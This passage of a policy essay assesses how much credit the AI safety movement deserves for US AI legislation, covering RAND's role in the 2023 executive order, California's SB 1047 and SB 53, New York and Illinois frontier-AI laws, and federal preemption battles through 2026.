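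Matheny said a few days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. According to Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Politico later reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on Section 4. A RAND spokesman said only that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts differ less than they seem to, since a detailed written recommendation is more or less a draft. An AI researcher complained to Politico that an organisation which proposes the key provisions first is running "an influence operation" and no longer giving technical help, a remark that the conservative site Liberty Nation repeated. The spokesman defended RAND by saying that it exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting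 Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee. This adds little to his case, because Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before the signing, when RAND was presumably already advising the White House. He could have been telling senators what he had already told the president's staff, or what he knew they had decided.

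RAND's part is well established, but Biden would almost certainly have issued an order without it. ChatGPT had alarmed the public, OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing, and in July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary promises from the leading companies to test their models before release. The order also went far beyond catastrophic risk, covering privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and jobs. Federal agencies completed more than a hundred actions in the first year, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Without RAND, the safety section might have had no computing threshold, or a different one. But other researchers were discussing thresholds that summer, and someone else could have suggested the number.

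Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. The testing institute at NIST survived under a new name. The order's most durable contribution to AI safety law is its numerical threshold, which California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use.

### California's two bills

The link between the AI safety field and Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, is a matter of public record. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs it and often helps write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors in 2024: the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic inequality.

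An essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, goes further. Quoted at length in the newsletter From the New World, it alleges that Dan Hendrycks and the Center "drafted the bill in all but name". This is an opponent's inference from the Center's sponsorship, though not a far-fetched one. The essay also quotes the Center's lawyer Nathan Calvin, who said it had set up the Action Fund after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". Wiener was evidently as eager to find experts as they were to find a legislator. Ball adds that Wiener had worked with effective altruists for years to make it easier to build housing.

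SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Much of the industry opposed the bill, as did the AI scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and several California Democrats in Congress, including Pelosi. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

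California's legislature probably would not have passed a bill like SB 1047 in 2024 without the Center. Although it never became law, SB 1047 is therefore the clearest case of legislation written by the field.

Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics co-led by Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to match. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. It has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and none of SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Credit for SB 53 belongs to the sponsors, who kept the issue under discussion, and to Newsom and the academics, who decided how much could pass.

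SB 53 has since shaped federal drafting. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53's, covers the same three kinds of danger and makes the same exception for lawful federal activity. Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen all of these independently, so the resemblance is evidence of influence in this case.

### New York and Illinois

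New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version that Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got through the legislature in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, the week after Trump ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that the law will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

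In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly |
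| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the California and New York laws | Yearly from 2028 |

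The field deserves less direct credit for the New York and Illinois laws than for California's. Bores has a degree in computer science and used to work at the software company Palantir, so he had little need for a think tank to explain the subject. Hochul's changes brought New York's law closer to California's SB 53, which that state's governor had already reviewed and signed. In Illinois, the link is mainly in the wording of the law. State legislators often copy each other, so New York and Illinois would probably have followed California even without encouragement. Without California's law, they would have had no tested model to copy, and their own laws might not exist. Most of the field's influence on these two laws therefore came through SB 53.

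Outside audits are an exception. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required them, and less than two years later another large state had made them law. This gives some support to the strategy of asking for more than advocates expect to get the first time.

### The attempts to block state laws

State laws matter more while Congress has no law of its own. AI companies that disliked the state laws asked the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

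Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, did more than any other senator to kill the provision. She had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. Child-safety groups, state attorneys general and many Republican governors also opposed the provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode campaigned against it, and Dario Amodei wrote an article opposing it. But the 99 to 1 vote did not depend on the AI safety groups, because Blackburn and the governors would have fought for their own states' laws even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

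Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and failed to get the language into the annual defence act. Trump then acted alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) sets out the sequence. His order of 11 December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. (The December order said that the national standard should leave child-safety laws alone,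 a fair indication of which opponents the White House took most seriously.)

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at every step that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law. No court has settled the question, but the pressure on states may have worked anyway. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a weaker law that relies on notices to consumers. The original law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so its replacement set back the AI ethics agenda more than AI safety.

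Congress kept looking for a bargain over state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required audits of the biggest developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates objected and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would block only new state duties of the kinds it imposes itself.

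On 19 November Trahan's office published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws and leaving stronger ones in place. The election two weeks earlier, which gave her party control of the House from January, is a more likely cause than safety advocates' influence, although they had good reason to want this. Someone would still have to decide whether, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline makes its law "more protective" than a federal one with a longer deadline and heavier fines.

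### The missing federal law

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI safety. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The White House came close to acting first. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, frightened officials who had spent a year dismissing AI safety. Encode described a "minor panic" in the industry after news that Trump might require government testing and approval before companies could release their models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said on television that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Jason Green-Lowe's group had sought roughly the same requirement but shut down without achieving it.

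The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September was voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said at the event that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

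### Did a small network take over Washington?

Ball makes the most reasonable version of the charge in his essay. He wrote that almost every group doing policy work on AI in 2023 came out of effective altruism, and that legislators turned to these groups "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". That is an overstatement, since civil-rights groups and the companies had also shown up, but it explains the 2023 order and SB 1047 fairly well. The few people who had thought about advanced AI for years had little competition for some months.

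Ball also describes how that ended. Starting in autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer invited more than 150 people to a series of Senate forums, including critics of the field, unions and investors, and the talk in Washington grew calmer. IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined a lobbying effort to persuade Congress that strict safety rules would give China the lead. If a network had captured Congress, it lost two of the members most important to it within about a year. By spring 2024, Obernolte was telling Politico that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path", and Ted Lieu, who had once said AI "freaked" him out, wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent.

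In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act. By then the field had more lobbyists and Public First was well funded, so advocacy may have helped to change their minds. But Lieu had asked for a concrete threat, and Mythos was one. Mythos also led the White House to shift, though it had no wish to please effective altruists and soon circulated memos against them. The technology is a better explanation than any network for why officials with such different loyalties shifted within a few months of each other.

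State laws and chip controls are evidence against the opposite claim, that the field has achieved little. From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois will require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Former CSET researchers also helped to design the chip controls that China's AI companies have spent four years working around. Without those researchers, the part of the controls most closely tied to AI would probably have come later.

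Still, the field got the most policy when it needed the fewest people to agree. A handful of officials could write an export rule or a section of an executive order, but one new president could revoke the order in a day and sell exemptions from the rule. SB 53 needed the approval of both chambers of California's legislature and of a governor who had vetoed SB 1047, and at least the tolerance of the companies. It requires much less than SB 1047 would have, and Trump's task force has so far not persuaded a court to strike it down.
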